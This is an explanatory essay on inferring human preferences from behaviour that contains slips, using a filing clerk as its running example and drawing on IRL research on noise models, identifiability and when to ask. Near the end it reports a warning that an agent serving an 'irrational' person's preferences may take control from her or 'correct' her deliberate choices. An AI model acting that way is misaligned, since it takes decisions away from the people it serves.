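A learner could instead give each recorded action a hidden flag that marks it as trustworthy or not, and assume that few actions are untrustworthy. It can then flag an action that fits badly with the rest as untrustworthy and ignore it. This is a sensible way to treat sparse noise, meaning rare errors scattered through otherwise good behaviour. If the clerk once files a contract under Payroll, the learner needn't change its estimate of what she wants.

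This approach fails when slips are repeated. Suppose 5% of actions are untrustworthy, and an untrustworthy click lands on any of the five folders with equal probability. A clerk who wants Credit Notes then clicks Invoices with probability 0.05/5 = 0.01, and one who wants Invoices clicks it with probability 0.96. Summing over the flag's two possible values gives the epsilon-noise model again, and each slip favours Invoices by 96 to 1. Credit Notes remains a plausible goal only if a separate flag marks each of the 26 slips as untrustworthy, and each flag makes that explanation less probable, whereas a single false preference explains all the slips.

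Letting one flag cover a whole context would reduce this penalty, because it would apply only once. The learner would still have to specify where the untrustworthy clicks go, since random clicks would scatter the notes over all five folders.

### Letting past actions predict future ones

The Boltzmann policy distribution of Laidlaw and Dragan comes closer to a model of slips, because it can learn that a person keeps making the same error. It assumes that she adopts a whole policy π, a way of acting in every state, with a probability that depends on its expected total reward J(π):

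P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Each action a person takes is evidence about her policy, and so helps predict what she will do next. In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a person has been taking a longer route to work. For the fifth day, the ordinary Boltzmann-rational model gives the shortest route a probability of 72%, while the policy distribution gives the longer route 73%.

A setting called α controls how quickly the predictions change, and it is small for people who tend to do the same thing each time. If rewards are ignored and the clerk has five folders to choose from, one click on Invoices raises the predicted chance of another from 20% to 60% when α = 0.2, the value used in most of the experiments. Three clicks raise it to 80%. When α = 1, three clicks raise it only to 50%.

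Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked in three kitchens. The ordinary Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other human players, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes. In each kitchen, a player repeatedly took the same poor action in a particular situation. The policy distribution learned to predict that action, while the ordinary model kept predicting something else.

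Some of that advantage came from predicting that players would stand still, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. Without those actions, the ordinary model did better, but the policy distribution still beat it. Agents trained with partners drawn from the policy distribution also cooperated better with a program that imitated people than agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners did. Giving the agents a memory of the program's past actions made little difference.

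All these experiments took the reward as known, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work. An extreme version of their idea suggests why it might help with that inference. Suppose the clerk settles on one folder for credit notes that follow a long run, and uses it every time. With β = 3 and a value gap of 1, she has about a 4% chance of settling on Invoices if she wants Credit Notes, and about an 83% chance if she wants Invoices. Three notes in Invoices then favour a preference for Invoices by about 20 to 1, the same as one note would, because the second and third follow from the first. The ordinary model treats them as three independent choices and gives about 8,100 to 1.

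This version would be just as slow to detect a real preference for Invoices, because it would count seventy notes filed there as one. Unlike the full model, it also can't describe a clerk who sometimes files the notes correctly. But even the full model can't predict her slip until she has made it. It weights policies only by their reward, so until she misfiles a note, it gives Contracts the same probability as Invoices. Weighting the policies by how often she has clicked each folder in the past would make Invoices the more likely error from the start.

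## Telling a slip from a preference when behaviour fits both

A learner given the clerk's slip rate could put the odds at about 10¹⁶ to 1 that she wanted all 40 credit notes in Credit Notes, even though she filed 26 of them in Invoices. Those odds also depend on assuming that a clerk who wanted them in Invoices would hardly ever put one in Credit Notes. If the learner has to estimate both error rates from the recording, that confidence disappears.

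### Two accounts of the same record

Suppose the firm sends most of its invoices at the end of the month, so all 40 of these notes arrive then, and an auditor visits in the same week. One explanation is that the clerk always wants credit notes in Credit Notes, and she slipped 26 times by clicking Invoices out of habit. Another is that she wants month-end credit notes beside their invoices so the auditor can find them, and she slipped 14 times by forgetting this and using the usual folder.

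Under both accounts, a month-end note has a 65% chance of going to Invoices, and they agree about the other 60 notes. They therefore give the whole recording the same probability, so it doesn't change the learner's odds between them. Another year of the same work would make the percentages more precise without favouring either account. A learner that can set any slip rate in any direction can treat any action as a slip, including one the person meant. It could even infer that she wants credit notes in Payroll and slips every time.

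The same problem appears in the algebra if the learner lets β depend on the state. For a choice between two folders, the Boltzmann-rational model then gives

ln [P(Credit Notes) / P(Invoices)] = β(s) × Δ(s)

where Δ(s) is how much more she values Credit Notes in that state. For the month-end notes, the record fixes the left side at ln(14/26), or −0.62. That could mean β = 0.62 and Δ = −1, or β = 6.2 and Δ = −0.1, so the strength of her preference is unknown. It could also mean β = −0.62 and Δ = 1, which describes a clerk who wants Credit Notes and tends to click the other folder. Most learners forbid a negative β, and this settles the matter by assumption in favour of the audit preference. Lerner's method, which lets β vary in this way, needs data from several people for a similar reason.

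Preference models are just as flexible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behaviour can be rationalised by some reward function, provided every action has a nonzero probability. If the demonstrator model is wrong, that reward function may not be the one the person has.

Some ambiguity remains even when the learner knows exactly how a person turns goals into actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines the reward only up to a potential, which amounts to a bonus the person receives on entering a state and loses on leaving it. Such a bonus doesn't change which actions are best. Observing people in several environments helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments differ enough, an inferred reward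 can transfer to new ones without being fully identified.

With other biases, knowing the mechanism isn't enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers people whose preferences shift as a reward draws near, such as someone who buys a gym membership meaning to exercise and then goes home instead. It proves that, in general, such a person's behaviour doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for her, even if the learner knows how she discounts the future. A habit that took over every time would have the same effect. If the clerk always clicked Invoices after a long run, whatever she wanted, even a learner with a perfect model of her habit would learn nothing from those clicks about what she wanted.

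### Why simplicity doesn't decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in its most general form. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, biases included. A pair is compatible with her behaviour π if p(R) = π. A planner that outputs π regardless of the reward is compatible with every reward function, so even a learner that knows what she would do in every situation can't recover R.

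Several absurd pairs therefore fit as well as the true one.

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and every click is habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly the clicks she makes and never errs |
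| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |
| The true planner, reversed | The true reward function with its sign reversed | She wants documents in the wrong folders and is bad at putting them there |

The first row is a slip model and the second is a preference model, both without limits. An agent can't protect itself by hedging between the pairs, because whatever it does, some compatible reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible one.

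When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. A program for any compatible pair can also produce the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three pairs in the table need only that shortest program and a few extra lines, so they are always close to the minimum length. The fourth needs only the program for the true pair and two changes of sign.

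They also argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the minimum, because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. It has to specify how strongly each bias operates and why, for example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is open to doubt, because the shortest program that generates the clerk's clicks might contain her goals and her habits, which together could compress much of her behaviour. If she also types last year's date in January, a single rule about habit would cover both errors, whereas a preference model would need a separate odd wish for each. But even if the true pair were the simplest, its reversed twin would be almost as simple, and an agent that chose the twin would do the opposite of what she wants.

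### What the psychology of slips can supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The learner can't get these from observation alone. People must share many of them, because they constantly judge one another's errors and often agree.

A learner can reasonably assume that people tend to do what serves their goals, which is enough to rule out the reversed pair. Psychology adds more detailed constraints, but these depend on a further assumption. Hardwick's experimenters counted pressing an old key as an error because they had set the task and assumed participants were trying to do it. If a learner accepts that assumption, it can use the experiments to constrain its model of the planner. For example, capture errors appear where two routines separate, and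 they favour the more practised one. A slip model with these limits can't explain a run of credit notes in Contracts, a folder the clerk rarely opens and whose name resembles no other, so those notes would count as evidence of something she wants.

The same constraints favour the first account of the month-end notes, though not decisively. After forty invoices, a clerk who wants a note in Invoices would be led there by both intention and recent practice, so it would be odd for her to choose Credit Notes 35% of the time. But psychology doesn't establish how often this clerk forgets an exception.

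Memory researchers have a way to measure habit and intention separately when they know the right answer. Hay (1997), in *Separating habit and recollection in young and elderly adults*, compared a condition in which habit opposed the right answer with one in which habit favoured it. For the clerk, suppose the firm sets a practice batch and states where everything goes. Let C be the probability that her intention controls the click, and H the probability that she clicks Invoices when it doesn't. Then

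P(Invoices | invoice) = C + (1 − C) × H

P(Invoices | credit note) = (1 − C) × H

If she files 99% of invoices correctly after long runs and puts 65% of credit notes in Invoices, subtracting the second rate from the first gives C = 0.34, and H is then about 0.98. This means she is in control about a third of the time and otherwise almost always clicks Invoices. The calculation assumes that C and H are the same for both kinds of document.

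Some evidence suggests that such estimates measure two different things. Hay and Jacoby (1999), in *Separating Habit and Recollection in Young and Older Adults*, found that older adults were worse at recollection than young adults but did not differ from them in habit. *Dissociating automatic and controlled processes in a memory-search task*, a study meant to explain action slips, reports that response speed affected the controlled process but not automatic influences. Both findings fit a model in which circumstances change how often habit takes over but not what the habit is.

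### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could work out people's biases from their behaviour instead of having a programmer specify them. Because of the impossibility result, they had to make some assumptions, and they tried two sets. In both, the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. In one, the learner also knows the reward function for some of the tasks, and in the other, the demonstrator is also close to optimal.

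The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs behaviour. The method with known rewards trained the planner on 7,000 small grid worlds, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. The other method first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted 8,000 demonstrations. The demonstrators were also simulated. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and each of these six also had a noisy version.

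| Planner | Average share of the possible reward earned with the inferred reward functions |
|---|---|
| Imitates an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Imitates a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started near optimal, then learned jointly with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Learned jointly with the rewards from a random start | 2.6% |

In the last row, the learner drops both extra assumptions. Its reward functions were almost worthless, but in new grids it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that a learner has separated someone's goals from their errors.

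Learning a bias helped less than it appears to, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, a learner with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while learners with learned planners earned about 87%. The exact planner also did well with biased demonstrators as long as they had no random noise, but it earned less than 10% with two of the noisy ones. Assuming the demonstrator was optimal often worked too, since a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners will need something between learning biases freely and specifying known ones. They also cautioned that they had tested only simple simulated tasks and no real people.

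None of these demonstrators made slips, and two of the assumptions fit slips badly. A clerk acts differently on the same screen after forty invoices than after five, so the learner would have to treat these as different environments. She is close to optimal over her work as a whole but not on month-end credit notes, so a learner that assumed she was nearly optimal would tend to explain her behaviour there by the audit preference. Tasks with known rewards are a more promising way to learn about slips.

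### Changing the situation

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think her cards are better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will win because he seems confident. Most people would settle the question by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this test relies on normative assumptions. One of these assumptions must be that she wants the same thing in both games.

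Tests of the clerk need a similar assumption, that her wishes stay the same when the firm changes something that should affect only her slips.

| Test | If the misfiled notes were slips | If they were deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Set a month-end batch with a stated filing rule | She breaks the rule about as often as before | She follows the rule |
| Record a clerk who mostly files credit notes | That clerk puts month-end notes in Credit Notes | That clerk makes the same exception, if it is office practice |
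| Reverse the mix of documents | Credit notes go to the right folder, and some invoices go to Credit Notes | Month-end credit notes still go to Invoices |
| Show "credit note" in large letters above the list of folders | Fewer notes go to Invoices | Nothing changes |
| Increase the cost of a misfiled note | Depends on how habit works | Depends on why she made the exception |

Suppose the firm reverses the mix. Near the end of the next month, it gives her a backlog of credit notes, so that she files them in runs of forty with an occasional invoice in between. The auditor is still coming. If she was making exceptions on purpose, about 65% of the credit notes should still go to Invoices. If she was slipping, the rate should fall to about 7%, as it was away from long runs of invoices, or lower. Suppose she puts one of the first ten in Invoices and nine in Credit Notes. The odds in favour of slips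 are then

(0.067 / 0.65) × (0.933 / 0.35)⁹ ≈ 700 to 1

A learner that began with even odds would now be about 99.9% sure that she was slipping. If she had put seven of the ten in Invoices, the odds would be about 440,000 to 1 in favour of a deliberate exception. Both calculations treat the ten filings as independent, so they overstate the evidence if she tends to repeat herself.

This test leaves one rival explanation, that the clerk wants credit notes in Invoices only when they follow a long run of invoices. It predicts the same ten filings as a slip does. The invoices in the backlog can help separate the two. Suppose the slip model predicts that she will put 30% of them in Credit Notes and the rival predicts 1%. If she puts three of ten there, the odds favour slips by about 2,400 to 1. Someone could still make the rival fit by adding a wish for invoices in Credit Notes after long runs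 of credit notes, and no recording could refute that. The learner therefore has to assume that people don't care how many invoices came before, which is a normative assumption but a safe one. If she put no invoices in Credit Notes, that would be weaker evidence, because a few days may be too short for the new habit to form.

The other tests also have weaknesses. A clerk who knows that a batch is a test may slow down, and then her slips will disappear along with any deliberate exceptions. A colleague may have different wishes as well as different habits. If the suspected slip is a mode error, the firm should make the mode obvious instead of naming the document, for example by showing the sort order above the list. Raising the stakes is the least decisive test, because higher stakes would stop some kinds of habit as well as an exception that she made only for convenience.

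If the clerk moves a note from Invoices to Credit Notes a minute after filing it, the first click was probably a slip. Leaving the note in Invoices is much weaker evidence that she meant to file it there, because people don't notice all their slips.

### Exceptions and lessons that look like slips

A learner with a good slip model can make the opposite error and ignore a deliberate choice. If it assumes a slip rate of 65% after long runs, the clerk would have to file eight notes in a row in Invoices to overcome odds of 20 to 1 against the audit exception. If the learner also raises its estimate of the slip rate with each new note, the clerk may never overcome those odds.

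Some odd-looking actions are meant to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some people to perform a task and others to show a partner how it works. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Those who were showing took a path that best ruled out the other goals on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. In the second, 58 people crossed a grid where some colours of tile were safe and others took away points. The showing group returned to squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the doing group. They often looped between safe tiles to make clear that the tiles were safe.

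To a learner that expects efficient movement, a loop looks like an error. Ho and colleagues modelled it as a choice by a teacher who thinks about what an observer will conclude:

P(path | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | path)^α

A higher α means that the teacher tries harder to pick the clearest path. This model fitted the showing group better than ordinary planning did, even when ordinary planning allowed more noise, so the loops weren't random. A standard reward-inference algorithm also learned the true rewards better from the showing group than from the doing group. A learner that filtered out the loops as slips would therefore lose some of its best evidence about the rewards.

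The clerk might do something similar if she knows that an agent will learn from her. She might open Credit Checks, close it, and then open Credit Notes to show that the two are different. A learner with a model of description errors would dismiss the first click as a mistake, although it was deliberate. Recordings of ordinary work should contain fewer such lessons, since most people at work are trying to get the job done.

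### When to ask

One error can waste much more time than the other. Suppose that finding a misfiled credit note takes ten minutes, and fetching one from the other folder takes an auditor two. With 40 notes a month, an agent that mistakes slips for a preference wastes 400 minutes, and one that mistakes a preference for slips wastes 80. If the agent can't ask the clerk, it should adopt the exception only when it is more than 83% sure that the clerk wants it.

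*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack, and a robot infers that she likes flashy packaging. A capture error is similar in that the clerk hasn't weighed Credit Notes and rejected it. In simulations of five types of wrong assumption, the median loss was zero for every type, but for one type the mean loss was about 2.1 and the largest was nearly 25. In that type, the learner's list of options included the best one, which the person hadn't considered, and omitted some that she had. Her choice could then be the worst on the learner's list, which led the learner to infer the opposite of what she wanted.

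Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe policy when it sees a choice it had treated as impossible. That wouldn't help with the credit notes, because Invoices is always a possible choice. Their other suggestion, asking the person which options she had, would help.

An agent that mistakes preferences for slips and "corrects" deliberate actions takes decisions away from the person who made them, a harm that lost minutes don't measure. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an agent trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would have a reason to take control from her. An overly flexible slip model makes this more likely because it can make anyone look irrational.

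Asking is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected loss from either guess. If p is the probability that she wants the exception and her answer is reliable, the agent should ask when

cost of asking < min[p × cost of ignoring a real exception, (1 − p) × cost of adopting a false one]

If a question takes one minute and the answer settles a month of filing, the agent should ask whenever p is between 1.25% and 99.75%. If the question concerns a single note, the agent should ask only when p is between 50% and 90%. It should therefore ask about recurring patterns but not about most isolated clicks. It should also ask before doing anything hard to undo, such as moving old files.

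The wording and timing of the question also matter. It is better to ask the clerk "Where should credit notes go at the end of the month?" than "Why did you click Invoices last Tuesday?", which could lead her to invent a reason for something she may not remember doing. Asking just before she files a note may prevent the slip the question was meant to detect. Her answer may still be unreliable, as Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. She may also be wrong about what the firm wants, so if her answer conflicts with the filing rule, the agent should ask her manager.
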